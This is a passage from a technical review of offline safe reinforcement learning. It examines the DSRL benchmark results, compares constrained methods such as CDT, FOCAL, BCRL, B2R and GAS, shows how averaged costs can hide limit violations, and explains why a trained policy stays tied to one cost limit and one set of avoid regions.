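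## How well do the methods keep their limits in tests?

Most papers use DSRL to test whether methods keep their limits. Liu and colleagues built this benchmark around the simulated datasets described earlier. A good score means only that a policy's average cost stayed below the limit in a simulator.

### The DSRL benchmark

DSRL has 38 tasks in three simulators. Safety-Gymnasium supplies 21 of them. In 16, a simple robot or car has to reach a goal, press buttons, push an object or drive in circles. In the other five, a walking or swimming robot has to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym has eight similar tasks with shorter episodes. MetaDrive has nine driving tasks, in which collisions, leaving the road and speeding all incur a cost.

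Liu and colleagues varied the cost limit while collecting the data, so the recorded behavior ranges from cautious to reckless. For the driving tasks, they also varied the aggressiveness of a standard driver model.

The evaluation uses three cost limits per task, which are 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. Each method is trained with three random seeds for each limit, and each resulting policy runs for 20 episodes, so every published score is an average over 180 episodes.

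The normalised reward is

(R − r_min)/(r_max − r_min),

where R is the policy's return, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task. A policy can score below 0 or above 1. The highest recorded return may come from a trajectory that broke the limit, so a score of 0.5 can be close to the best that a safe policy could achieve. For the normalised cost, defined earlier, the benchmark adds a small number to both the cost and the limit, which prevents division by zero when κ = 0. Safety comes first in the ranking: a policy that breaks the limit counts as unsafe whatever its reward.

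### The 2023 results

Liu and colleagues tested seven methods. One was the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a sequence model that takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs. Two others only imitated the data. BC-All copied every trajectory, and BC-Safe copied only those whose total cost was within the limit. The table gives their averages on 15 representative Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with two columns calculated from their task-by-task scores.

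| Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks over the limit | Worst task's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 0.41 | 2.88 | 9 of 15 | 18.21 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.40 | 2.06 | 12 of 15 | 6.58 |
| CPQ | 0.36 | 3.15 | 10 of 15 | 12.51 |
| COptiDICE | 0.23 | 1.54 | 9 of 15 | 7.58 |
| CDT | 0.48 | 1.01 | 9 of 15 | 1.68 |
| BC-All | 0.34 | 2.30 | 9 of 15 | 13.10 |
| BC-Safe | 0.27 | 0.60 | 2 of 15 | 1.10 |

CDT and BCQ-Lag broke the cost limit on the same number of tasks, but their average costs are very different. CDT's violations were usually small, whereas BCQ-Lag's average was raised by one task in which a running robot incurred 18 times the permitted cost. Without that task, BCQ-Lag's average would be 1.78.

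Liu and colleagues blame errors in the cost critic, which can make a policy either unsafe or too cautious, as in the earlier two-route example. They inferred this from the pattern of scores, without measuring the critics' errors directly. CPQ showed both problems. On the two tasks where a car had to press buttons, its cost was about 10 and 12.5 times the limit. On the driving tasks, its average cost was 0.06, but its reward was −0.06, below that of the worst recorded trajectory.

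### Why copying safe trajectories did so well

BC-Safe deletes the trajectories that broke the limit and imitates the rest, without a cost critic or multiplier. It still kept the limit far more often than algorithms designed to do so. The datasets must therefore contain enough safe behaviour for a policy to copy, so a lack of safe examples cannot explain most of the other methods' failures. A more complicated method that breaks the limit more often than BC-Safe needs some other advantage to justify its use. In 2023 only CDT clearly had one, earning much more reward with only small violations.

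BC-Safe is not reliably safe either. According to the benchmark's appendix, its costs are below the limit on all tasks, but the full results show seven exceptions among the 38 tasks, the worst with a cost of 3.38.

Imitating safe trajectories can fail partly because some of them were safe only by luck. Liu and colleagues point out that the goal, button and push tasks start from random layouts, so a robot sometimes has a clear path to its target. Even a robot with an unsafe policy can then finish with no violations, and the filter keeps its trajectory as an example of safe behaviour. Task length may matter too, as Liu and colleagues suggest that shorter episodes make training easier. BC-Safe's worst result came from a car driving in circles for 500 steps in Safety-Gymnasium. On an almost identical 300-step task in Bullet-Safety-Gym, its cost was 0.84.

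The filter also needs enough trajectories below the limit. As an earlier section noted, imitating safe trajectories failed on seven of eight tasks at a limit of 5. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* reports that less than 3% of trajectories had zero cost in the three running-robot datasets it examined.

Liu and colleagues also altered the datasets to see what the methods depended on. With more trajectories, most methods had lower costs. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were especially sensitive to the amount of data, whereas CDT performed well with less. In another test, they relabelled up to 10% of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward to imitate bad records. CPQ's reward on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks then fell sharply and its cost rose. Removing the high-reward trajectories from the low-cost half of the data made policies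 riskier in Bullet-Safety-Gym, because the remaining high rewards came mostly from dangerous behaviour.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods do much better, at least in the papers that introduce them. The three papers compared below all used the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. The cost limit was 5 in the O3SRL paper (Chemingui and colleagues) and the FOCAL paper, while the BCRL paper (Brahmanage and Kumar) used the original limits of 10, 20 and 40. Each cell gives the average normalised reward, then the average normalised cost, with the number of tasks over the limit in brackets. The O3SRL averages and all the counts are calculated from the published task scores.

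| Method | O3SRL paper, limit 5 | FOCAL paper, limit 5 | BCRL paper, limits 10, 20, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.61, 2.07 (6) | 0.63, 2.09 (6) | 0.68, 1.04 (3) |
| CPQ | 0.30, 0.83 (3) | 0.32, 5.28 (6) | not tested |
| COptiDICE | 0.55, 8.80 (7) | 0.55, 7.64 (7) | not tested |
| CAPS | 0.43, 0.99 (2) | not tested | 0.57, 0.86 (1) |
| CCAC | 0.59, 6.59 (4) | not tested | 0.54, 1.07 (1) |
| FISOR | 0.37, 0.54 (2) | 0.39, 0.10 (0) | not tested |
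| LSPC | not tested | 0.43, 0.32 (1) | 0.60, 1.01 (4) |
| O3SRL | 0.51, 0.16 (0) | not tested | not tested |
| FOCAL | not tested | 0.54, 0.17 (0) | not tested |
| BCRL | not tested | not tested | 0.58, 0.67 (0) |

(CAPS switches between several trained policies according to the limit, and CCAC gives the limit to the policy and critics as an input.)

In every column, the paper's own method stayed within the limit on all eight tasks. O3SRL, FOCAL and BCRL earned similar rewards, but none of the three papers compares its method with either of the others. BCRL's reward of 0.58 was also measured under looser limits, which allow higher rewards, so it does not show that BCRL is better than FOCAL, which earned 0.54.

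The pattern is similar on the other simulators. BCRL averaged a reward of 0.38 and a cost of 0.57 over all 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and a reward of 0.69 and a cost of 0.81 on the driving tasks. LSPC earned a slightly higher reward on the driving tasks, 0.74, but its average cost was 1.24. The FOCAL paper used 26 of the 38 tasks, with cost limits of 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere, and both FOCAL and FISOR stayed within the limits on all 26. FOCAL earned more than FISOR on the paper's nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks (0.47 against 0.33), but FISOR earned slightly more on the driving tasks (0.36 against 0.35) with a much lower cost.

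These figures suggest progress since 2023. The older methods still fail badly when researchers rerun them at tight limits, but several newer methods, built on quite different principles, do not. Choosing the best of the newer methods is much harder.

### The same method can get very different scores

Two columns of the table use the same eight tasks and the same limit. Their results are similar for CDT but very different for CPQ, even though, according to the papers, both tests used the public implementation of CPQ from the benchmark's software library. On the task where a car drives along a track, CPQ had a normalised cost of 0.20 in Chemingui and colleagues' test and 10.49 in the FOCAL paper's.

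FISOR also was unsafe in one paper's tests and safe in another's. Chemingui and colleagues measured costs of 1.28 for a rolling ball and 2.52 for a drone, and concluded that FISOR could not keep a limit of 5, although it was designed for zero violations. The FOCAL paper reports 0.00 and 0.55 on the same two tasks. Both papers used FISOR's released code. With only three seeds, chance could explain part of the difference, and so could settings or software versions. The published scores do not identify the cause.

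LSPC's results are even harder to reconcile. For a circling car, the FOCAL paper reports a normalised cost of 0.05 at a limit of 5, which is an actual cost of 0.25. Brahmanage and Kumar report an average normalised cost of 1.88 over limits of 10, 20 and 40, so LSPC's actual cost must have been at least 18.8 at one of those limits. The two papers presumably used very different settings for LSPC's level of caution, which is not determined by the limit κ.

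Researchers do not always rerun the methods they compare against. Brahmanage and Kumar's averages for CDT match the figures published in 2023 to two decimal places in all three simulators, which suggests that they reused those scores. Reusing scores is reasonable when the protocol is identical, but it carries over any weakness in the original run.

The FOCAL paper reports the same standard deviations for CDT and LSPC as Brahmanage and Kumar's paper, for both reward and cost on all nine driving tasks, even though the two papers have different limits and average scores. Independent experiments would almost never produce 36 matching numbers. Until someone explains the match, readers can't rely on the FOCAL paper's figures to judge how much these two baselines vary between runs.

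Such differences between tests of one method are far larger than the gaps between O3SRL, FOCAL and BCRL. Ranking the three would require one team to run all of them with the same limits and more than three seeds.

### What an average cost can hide

DSRL averages over episodes, seeds and limits, and papers often average over tasks as well. A failure can disappear at any of these stages.

Suppose a policy has a cost of 30 in Safety-Gymnasium, whatever limit the designer sets. Dividing by the limit gives a normalised cost of 1.5 at a limit of 20, 0.75 at 40 and 0.375 at 80. The average is 0.875, which is below 1, so the benchmark counts the method as safe on this task even though it exceeded the strictest limit by 50%.

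An average over tasks can hide how often a method keeps its limit. In Chemingui and colleagues' test, CAPS had an average cost of 0.99 times the limit. Its cost was almost zero on six tasks, but about twice the limit on a seventh and 5.7 times the limit on the eighth. In Brahmanage and Kumar's test, CCAC kept the limit on seven of eight tasks, but its cost on the other was 4.36 times the limit, which raised its average to 1.07 times the limit.

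An average cost within the limit can hide individual results far above it. On one of the button tasks, BCRL had a mean cost of 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10. Costs cannot be negative, so a standard deviation this large means that at least one of the averaged results was more than five times the limit. The average also hid a failure in one of O3SRL's three runs on a drone task, as described in an earlier section.

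Rare accidents are another problem, because 20 episodes are too few to detect them. If a robot drives into a hazard in one episode out of 50, there is a 67% chance that 20 test episodes will include no accident. Three seeds give 60 episodes at a single limit, as in the tests at a limit of 5. Even 60 episodes without an accident only rule out accident rates above about 5% per episode at 95% confidence, and this treats the three policies as if they were one. That may be good enough for a wheeled robot that could drive into a puddle in a warehouse, but it is clearly not good enough for a car.

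### Scoring a zero-violation method on its average

FISOR and FOCAL are designed to avoid every violation, but DSRL scores them on average cost, as it does every other method. The FOCAL paper says that its results do not measure whether the constraint held at every step.

Its table allows a rough check against the stricter standard of no violations. FOCAL's cost was 0.00 on 10 of the 26 tasks, and FISOR's was 0.00 on seven. On the rest, the policies entered unsafe states at least sometimes. In a task where a car had to reach goals among hazards, for example, FOCAL had a normalised cost of 0.80 at a limit of 10, which is an average cost of 8 per episode. DSRL counts that as a success, but FOCAL did not meet its stated aim of no violations.

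The same paper reports how often FOCAL's hazard critic made mistakes. On steps before a violation later in the episode, the critic had classified as safe 12.5% of the chosen actions for a circling car, 22.1% for a circling four-legged robot and 25.7% for a drone. On steps with no later violation, it rejected between 9% and 32% of actions. The policy may be responsible for some of these errors, since it can follow a safe action with a bad one.

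These rates also show that a cost of zero in one test may not hold in another. The circling car has a cost of 0.00 in the main results, but its published error rates are possible together only if at least four of the 20 episodes in the critic's test contained a violation.

In tests by its designers, FOCAL stayed within the average limit on all four tasks when trained on a quarter of the trajectories, and so did FISOR. When trained on only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost, FOCAL had no violations on three running robots, but its reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on one and from 0.83 to 0.27 on another. It lost almost no reward on the third. Those trajectories still included some violations, so the test doesn't show whether FOCAL can learn about danger from perfectly safe data.

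### Using the simulator to choose settings

Researchers who develop an offline method on DSRL can use the simulator to choose settings, as was done for O3SRL, or to decide when to stop training, but a user with only a dataset has no simulator to guide these choices.

FOCAL chose 16 candidate actions per step after comparing 1, 4, 16 and 64 in the simulator. The number affected reward much more than safety. On a hopping robot, reward rose from 0.50 with one candidate to 0.83 with 16, and all four options stayed within the cost limit. The width of the distribution of action codes had a larger effect on safety. On the task with a car among hazards, three fixed widths gave costs of 1.36, 1.43 and 1.63, all over the limit, while narrowing the distribution near danger gave 0.80, which was within it. In its favour, FOCAL uses the same settings on every task rather than tuning them for each one.

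In a fairer test, researchers would fix every setting, including the stopping point, before the first simulated episode. They could also tune a method on some tasks and report its scores only on others.

### A test with real ships' records

Liu and colleagues asked other researchers to contribute real data, and Brahmanage and Kumar's paper includes a test that uses such data. The methods had to learn to navigate from recorded positions, speeds and headings of ships in the Singapore Strait, a crowded waterway with narrow lanes and restricted zones.

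| Navigator | Success rate | Close-quarters rate | Average error, metres | Average speed, m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded ships | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 | 4.44 |
| BCRL | 0.88 | 0.26 | 52 | 3.65 |
| CAPS | 0.73 | 0.23 | 87 | 5.67 |
| LSPC | 0.23 | 0.17 | 252 | 8.47 |
| CCAC | 0.00 | 0.11 | 371 | 21.41 |

The error is the average distance from the recorded ship's position, and the close-quarters rate is how often a ship came too near others. BCRL succeeded most often and followed the recorded routes most closely. It also had the highest close-quarters rate of the four learned methods, although the recorded ships' rate was higher.

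CCAC had the lowest close-quarters rate, but this means little because it failed on every voyage. It averaged 21 metres per second, or about 42 knots, far faster than the recorded traffic, and a ship that leaves the busy lanes at that speed will meet few others. CAPS is a more useful comparison with BCRL. Its close-quarters rate was 0.23 and BCRL's was 0.26, a difference within the reported spread of the runs, but CAPS completed 73% of voyages while BCRL completed 88%.

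The records are real, but speeds like CCAC's show that the learned voyages were simulated. Policies also score better on the test for resembling the captains, who came close to other ships fairly often. BCRL learned to navigate much as they did, with slightly fewer close encounters, and 12% of its voyages were unsuccessful.

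## Can one trained policy serve different cost limits?

A policy trained with a multiplier has no input for the cost limit κ, so changing the limit normally requires a new training run. This is inconvenient when the acceptable limit varies. For example, a warehouse operator might let robots cut through a puddle at night but want drier floors when visitors are present. Since 2023, researchers have built policies that take the limit as an input, most of which are sequence models that imitate recorded trajectories.

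### Why a policy trained for one limit does not suit another

Training uses the cost limit κ only to decide whether to raise or lower the multiplier λ, and the finished policy makes one fixed trade-off between reward and cost. Suppose a robot can take a long route with reward 6 and cost 0, a middle route with reward 9 and cost 1, or a short route with reward 10 and cost 4. The best policy takes the long route if the limit is 0, the middle route if it is 1, and the short route if it is 4. The multiplier also depends on the limit.

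| Limit κ | λ* | Best mixture of routes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | half long, half middle | 7.5 |
| 2 | 1/3 | two-thirds middle, one-third short | 9.33 |

The second policy would incur four times the permitted cost under a limit of 0.5. The first policy would be safe under a limit of 2, but its reward would be 1.8 points lower than the limit allows. Reusing the multiplier also fails, because the short route has a penalised reward of −2 at λ = 3, so the robot never takes it, however high the limit is.

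Varying κ during training is not an easy way out. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a moving limit could make the multiplier unstable and stop training from converging. An engineer who wants ten limits would therefore train ten policies. (The policy of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, which takes λ as an input, is an exception in principle. It uses κ only to update λ while it runs, so a user could change κ then.)

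Liu and colleagues also define what a single policy should achieve. For any limit between the lowest and highest total cost in the dataset, it should earn at least as much reward as the best recorded trajectory within that limit.

### The Constrained Decision Transformer

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, reads a sequence of items called tokens and predicts what comes next. The Decision Transformer of 2021 applied this to reinforcement learning by treating a trajectory as a sequence of states, actions and rewards still to come. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) adds the cost still to come, so each step has four tokens: the remaining reward, the remaining cost, the state and the action. The network takes the last few steps as input and learns to predict the recorded action, without a critic or a multiplier on cost.

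CDT applies hindsight relabelling to cost. In the 50-step trajectory from the first section, the remaining cost falls from 3 to 0 as the robot crosses the circle, so CDT learns from it as an example of how to behave with a cost target of 3.

To use the policy, a user enters a target reward and a target cost, say 80 and 10. The network picks an action, and the robot carries it out. If that step brings a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the next targets are 78 and 9. The user can therefore set a new cost limit by entering a different starting target cost.

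However, the user does not know which pairs of reward and cost targets are possible. Suppose the best recorded trajectories have reward 60 at cost 5, reward 80 at cost 12 and reward 95 at cost 30. A request for reward 90 at cost 10 matches none of them. The network might exceed the cost limit to get more reward, or stay within the limit and get less, and its training does not determine which.

Liu and colleagues handle impossible targets by adding training examples. Their algorithm draws an impossible pair of reward and cost targets at random and finds the highest-reward trajectory whose cost is within the target. In this example, that trajectory has reward 60 and cost 5. The algorithm adds a copy with the same states and actions, but raises every reward token by 30 and every cost token by 5, so the copy starts with a reward target of 90 and a cost target of 10. After enough such examples,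 the network responds to impossible targets by imitating the best safe trajectory. A few recorded trajectories combine high reward and low cost only by luck, so the algorithm also filters out outliers and samples from trajectories near the best one.

On five simulated tasks with a cost limit of 10, CDT stayed within the limit every time, with an average cost of 0.72 times the limit. Without the extra examples, it exceeded the limit on all five tasks and averaged 1.54 times the limit. A Decision Transformer with only an added cost token also exceeded the limit on all five, averaging 4.42 times the limit. Removing the randomness from CDT's policy raised its average to 4.55 times the limit, mostly because its cost on the running-car task reached 17.5 times the limit.

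Liu and colleagues then held the target reward fixed and varied the target cost, including values above the highest cost in the dataset. CDT's actual cost rose with the target but stayed below it, and levelled off once the target passed the highest recorded cost. A simpler imitation policy that received the state and the total cost of the episode adapted to some extent within the recorded range. Above that range, its cost rose sharply on one task and its reward dropped on others.

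Levelling off is reassuring, but high limits are easy to meet. If the limit exceeds every recorded cost, even a policy that repeats the highest-cost behaviour in the data stays within it. Tight limits are harder because few recorded trajectories combine low cost with high reward. Liu and colleagues list achieving zero violations as a remaining difficulty, along with the lack of any safety guarantee.

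### Boundary-to-Region: a target to match or a limit to stay under

Given a cost target of 10, CDT imitates trajectories whose remaining cost was about 10, but a user who enters 10 usually means "at most 10". *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues that CDT is wrong to treat the reward and cost targets alike. The reward target expresses a preference for more reward, while the cost target is an upper limit, so a trajectory that stays well below it is just as acceptable as one that reaches it.

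The paper's method, B2R, deletes every trajectory whose cost is above κ, then shifts the cost tokens of the rest so that each trajectory starts at κ. With κ = 10, trajectories that cost 2, 6 and 10 all start at 10 and end with 8, 4 and 0 left. The network then learns how to act under a limit of 10 from all three, while CDT would learn this mainly from the third. In the paper's experiments, this shift gave a better balance of reward and cost than three other ways of adjusting the tokens, such as multiplying them all by the same factor.

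The same paper tested whether CDT would become safe if a user entered a stricter target. With targets of 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the real limit, a circling car had costs of 0.61, 0.70, 0.76 and 0.90 times the limit, so stricter targets did lower the cost. On a driving task of medium difficulty, the costs were 1.85, 1.97, 1.86 and 1.92 times the limit. Changing the target had almost no effect there, and no setting in the test made the car safe. B2R's cost on that task was 0.63 times the limit.

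The main version of B2R lacks CDT's flexibility because it filters and shifts the data for one cost limit, κ. In an appendix, the researchers restore some of this flexibility by preparing the data separately for limits of 10, 20 and 40, merging the three datasets and training a single policy. The table compares this policy with policies trained for one limit each. The costs are totals per episode, calculated from the published normalised values.

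| Task | Limit | Shared policy: reward, cost | Separate policies: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy driving, light traffic | 10 | 0.70, 4.8 | 0.63, 2.6 |
| | 20 | 0.81, 22.4 | 0.80, 21.6 |
| | 40 | 0.86, 28.0 | 0.89, 32.4 |
| Ball rolling in a circle | 10 | 0.68, 9.0 | 0.65, 8.1 |
| | 20 | 0.71, 15.2 | 0.70, 15.8 |
| | 40 | 0.73, 15.6 | 0.65, 6.4 |
| Four-legged robot running | 10 | 1.00, 7.3 | 0.98, 4.5 |
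| | 20 | 1.00, 10.6 | 0.99, 9.2 |
| | 40 | 0.99, 12.8 | 1.00, 13.6 |

The shared policy earned almost as much reward as the separate policies. It exceeded the cost limit in one of nine cases, and the separate policy exceeded it in that case too. But all three limits were in the training data, so the test doesn't show how the shared policy would behave at a limit of 15 or 30.

Doubling the ball's cost limit from 20 to 40 also raised its cost by only 0.4. B2R's design may explain this. A trajectory with a cost of 6 appears in the merged data under all three limits, so a cost target of 40 is often paired with low-cost behaviour. The cost target excludes trajectories whose cost exceeds the limit, and the reward target has to guide the choice among those that remain.

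Filtering also leaves less data as the limit gets tighter. In a test on four tasks with a cost limit of 10, the researchers discarded some of the safe trajectories at random. With half of them left, B2R stayed within the limit on all four tasks. With 20% left, it exceeded the limit on one task. With 5% left, it exceeded the limit on two, with costs about 2.4 and 2.5 times the limit.

According to the paper's safety theorem, the total cost is at most κ with high probability if the network's implicit cost predictions are accurate and its planned cost leaves a margin below κ. However, the published proof establishes only a bound of κ plus half the margin, so the test results are the better reason to trust the method.

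### CCAC and RCDT: bringing the critics back

Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic (CCAC), published in 2025, gives the cost limit to a policy and critics rather than to a sequence model. It also models how the distribution of states and actions depends on the limit, because an action can be familiar under one limit and unfamiliar under another. Suppose many recorded cars took a bend at full speed, and every one of those trajectories had a total cost above 30. The data then contain plenty of examples of full speed for a limit of 40, but none for a limit of 5. A single detector trained on the whole dataset, like the one in CPQ, would classify the action as familiar in both cases.

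*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds critics to CDT. The resulting method, RCDT, keeps the four tokens and changes the training objective in three ways.

1. **Weights.** Each trajectory gets a weight that grows with its reward and shrinks as its cost rises past a reference level, so the network imitates cheap, high-reward trajectories more closely.
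2. **A reward critic.** The objective favours actions with high predicted reward, which lets the policy improve on what it imitates.
3. **A cost penalty.** The objective subtracts λ times the predicted cost, and λ rises or falls according to whether the predicted cost is above or below a fixed κ.

The third change brings back the fixed κ that CDT had removed. Bai and colleagues acknowledge the tension, calling κ a reference level for training and treating λ as a way to adjust caution rather than the exact multiplier for one limit. But if κ is 10 during training and a user later enters a target cost of 40, the network has learned under a penalty that discouraged costs that high. The same penalty may be too weak for a target of 5.

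Bai and colleagues tested one RCDT policy per task at all three of the benchmark's usual cost limits. RCDT's average normalised cost exceeded 1 on five of 34 tasks, compared with 11 for CDT. The largest gain was on the driving tasks, where average reward rose from 0.40 to 0.69 while average cost fell from 0.95 to 0.71. However, Bai and colleagues report only averages over the three limits, and a policy that ignored its cost target could still score well. The results are therefore weak evidence that RCDT adapts to the limit, though they are good evidence that it is safer than CDT overall.

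### GAS: replacing the user's targets with achievable ones

With CDT, B2R and RCDT, the user still has to choose a reward target. *GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from CDT's, removes most of this burden. GAS stands for Goal-Assisted Stitching, and its "goals" are amounts of reward and cost, not destinations.

The method trains two goal functions. Given a state, a reward target and a cost target, one function estimates the highest reward that recorded behaviour achieved from that state within the cost target. The other estimates the cost incurred in achieving that reward. If a user asks for reward 90 at cost 10 and the data support only 60 at cost 5, the functions should return roughly 60 and 5. The policy receives these estimates along with the original targets. Training with an asymmetric squared error, like the one FISOR uses, moves the estimates towards the better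 outcomes without basing them on a single lucky trajectory.

During training, GAS replaces each cost target with a random value between the actual cost that followed and the highest cost in the data. Behaviour with a cost of 6 can therefore serve as an example for a limit of 7, 20 or 60. B2R gets a similar effect by shifting tokens, but only for the limits its designers chose in advance.

GAS also cuts trajectories into shorter pieces. Suppose one recorded robot passed through a doorway on step 10 of 50, and another did so on step 40. A robot that reaches the doorway with ten steps left might do best to copy the first robot's next ten steps. But the first robot's remaining cost covers 40 steps, so it looks high next to the second robot's, which covers only ten. GAS records the reward and cost of every shorter stretch, which makes the two continuations comparable and lets the policy combine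 parts of different trajectories, a process researchers call stitching.

According to the GAS paper, CDT is poor at stitching partly because it bases each action on a history that may come from a mediocre trajectory. The history also seems to contribute little, since CDT did about equally well on a circling-car task whether it was given the last ten steps or only the current one. GAS therefore uses a plain network with no memory.

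Liu and colleagues tested GAS at limits of 10%, 20% and 30% of the highest recorded cost, which they call tight, and at 70%, 80% and 90%, which they call loose. The table gives the average reward and normalised cost on eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks for four methods that accept a new limit without retraining. The number in brackets is how many tasks went over the limit, calculated from the task scores.

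| Method | Tight limits | Loose limits |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.67, 1.12 (5) | 0.80, 0.76 (0) |
| CAPS | 0.58, 0.69 (2) | 0.77, 0.75 (1) |
| CCAC | 0.55, 1.31 (3) | 0.61, 0.65 (1) |
| GAS | 0.66, 0.67 (0) | 0.86, 0.87 (0) |

CDT exceeded tight cost limits and left some of its allowance unused under loose ones. On a task where a drone flies along a corridor, CDT's reward rose only from 0.61 to 0.70 when the limits were loosened, and it used less than half of the permitted cost. GAS's reward rose from 0.60 to 0.89, and it used 92% of the permitted cost. In a finer sweep of limits from 10% to 90%, published as curves, GAS stayed below the limit throughout, while CDT exceeded it on some tasks, mainly at limits below 30%.

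CCAC did worst at tight limits. Under its policy, a rolling ball incurred 3.65 times the permitted cost, and CCAC also exceeded the limit on all of the paper's four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, by incurring 1.5 to 4 times the permitted cost. GAS stayed within the limit on those four. But three of its twelve scores under tight limits were between 0.96 and 0.99 times the permitted cost, and each score is an average over three limits, so the policy may well have exceeded the strictest one.

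These results come from GAS's designers, and all the cost limits they tested lie inside the recorded range. Among the experiments described here, only the one in the CDT paper used limits outside that range.

### Two ways to use a remaining budget

CDT's cost target is a remaining budget that shrinks as the robot incurs costs, and CDT uses it to select which recorded behaviour to imitate. BCRL also tracks a remaining budget, but uses it to rule out actions whose costs would exceed it.

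The two approaches can differ sharply when outcomes depend on chance. In the earlier example, the building's lift works half of the time, and a broken lift means crossing an avoid region at a cost of 4. Suppose there is also a path around the building that always costs 1, and that half of the recorded robots took the path while half entered the building. With a cost target of 1, CDT imitates the robots that took the path, and its actual cost is 1. With a target of 0, the only matching trajectories come from robots that entered and found the lift working. CDT therefore always enters, and its average cost is 2, twice as high as with the target of 1.

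Filtering the data does not fix this. With κ = 1, B2R keeps the trajectories that took the path and the lucky half of those that entered the building. A third of the remaining trajectories enter the building, so a policy that copies them has an average cost of 1.33. A correct BCRL critic averages over both outcomes and assigns entering the building an expected cost of 2, so BCRL rejects that route when the budget is 1.

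Bai and colleagues analyse when matching targets works. Let ε be the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, α the share of recorded trajectories that hit both targets exactly, and H the number of steps. In an idealised setting with unlimited data, the mismatch between targets and results is at most proportional to

ε(1/α + 2)H².

In a fully predictable environment, ε is 0, and the policy hits its targets exactly if some recorded trajectory does. When ε is above 0, rare targets are risky, because the bracket grows from 12 to 102 if 1% of trajectories match instead of 10%. High reward at low cost is usually rare, which fits CDT's trouble with tight limits. As printed, though, the cost inequality only restricts how far the policy's cost can fall below the target. Safety requires restricting how far the cost can rise above it, and the paper's text describes the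 match as if the theorem covered both directions.

BCRL instead needs a critic that accurately predicts minimum future cost, and training a critic on fixed data is difficult. BCRL can combine parts of different trajectories, and it does not need a recorded example of each total cost. Neither approach helps much once a robot has exceeded its cost limit, because CDT's cost target becomes negative, which never happens in its training data, and BCRL's test rejects every action.

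A budget that shrinks within each episode is also stricter than an average limit. In the three-route example with κ = 2, BCRL would reject the short route every time, because one short trip has a cost of 4. The robot would always take the middle route, for a reward of 9 instead of 9.33. Many users would accept the lower reward for a limit that holds on every trip.

### A new limit keeps the old definition of cost

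A robot can count down its budget only if it observes each cost as it occurs, and Liu and colleagues list this requirement among CDT's limitations. The policy also depends on what counted as a cost in the recordings. Suppose every recorded cost came from one circular patch of floor. Lowering the limit from 10 to 2 makes the robot avoid that patch more, and raising it to 40 lets the robot cut across it.

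Suppose someone spills paint three metres to the left. No value of κ describes the new patch. If the robot can sense the paint and count each step in it as a cost, its remaining budget shrinks, and the policy steers more carefully around the old circle.

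## Why is a trained policy usually tied to one goal and one set of avoid regions?

The robot that learned to avoid the circle would normally need a new training run to avoid the spilled paint, and another to drive to a different target. Some of the reasons are mathematical and hold for any algorithm. Others come from researchers' choices about what to record or give the network as input, which could be changed.

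### Datasets store the cost as a number

Liu and colleagues list seven arrays in a DSRL dataset: observations, next observations, actions, rewards, costs and two arrays that mark where episodes end. The cost array has one number per step but not the rule that produced it, so an algorithm that has only these arrays can't compute what a step would have cost under a different rule. The reward array has the same limitation if the target changes.

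Someone who has the robot's recorded positions and the outline of the paint can fix this easily with a program that assigns a cost of 1 to each position inside the outline. If a trajectory spent 3 steps in the old circle and 4 in the current patch of paint, its new total cost is 4, or 7 if both patches count. The recorded actions and movements remain valid as long as the paint does not affect how the robot moves.

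The records may not contain positions, though. Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* page shows the observation for a task in which a robot drives in circles. The observation has 28 numbers, 12 from motion and direction sensors and 16 from a simulated lidar, which measures distances to objects. None is a map coordinate, so the program would first have to reconstruct the robot's position, for example from its compass heading and its distance from the circle. Enlarging an existing hazard is easier if the robot has a lidar for hazards, because the recorded distances show roughly which steps fall inside the larger hazard.

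Sometimes nobody can write a rule for the new costs. If the recorded costs came from passengers who pressed a button whenever a ride frightened them, there is no formula for what will frighten the next group. Where a rule does exist, it doesn't have to come from the recorded costs; the method in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* takes it from a separate description. So for avoid regions on a floor, this obstacle comes mostly from how people record data, and keeping the positions would remove it.

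### A cost critic works for one region

Recomputing the costs does not correct a critic already trained on the old ones. In the two-route example with κ = 1, the best policy takes the short route, which costs 4, on a quarter of trips. Suppose the avoid region grows until the long route spends 6 steps inside it. The old critic still predicts 0 for the long route and an average of 1 for the policy, but the real average is now 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 6 = 5.5. Further training with the same critic would not help, because the multiplier λ does not change when the predicted cost equals the limit.

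If an avoid region shrinks, the old policy still stays within the cost limit and only misses some reward. No step costs more than before, so the policy's total cost can't rise.

There is no general way to correct the old critic's output for a new region, because the output is a sum over steps. A prediction of 3 could mean three steps in the northern half of the circle or three in the southern half. If the new region is only the northern half, the correct prediction is 3 in the first case and 0 in the second.

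A policy's occupancy measure, its share of time in each state and action, does not depend on the cost function, so it can be used to calculate the policy's cost under any new one. A model that predicted this measure could therefore evaluate the old policy against the paint immediately, although it would have to learn much more than a single total cost. Finding a policy that drives around the paint would still be a new optimisation problem.

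An ordinary cost critic also depends on the policy, and therefore on the goal. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy* (Cao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses a cost function c(s, a) that doesn't depend on the goal, but its cost critic Q_C(s, a, g) still needs the goal as an input. For example, driving forward at a junction may lead to no cost if the robot then turns towards the loading dock, but to a cost of 2 if it continues through a hazard to the charging station.

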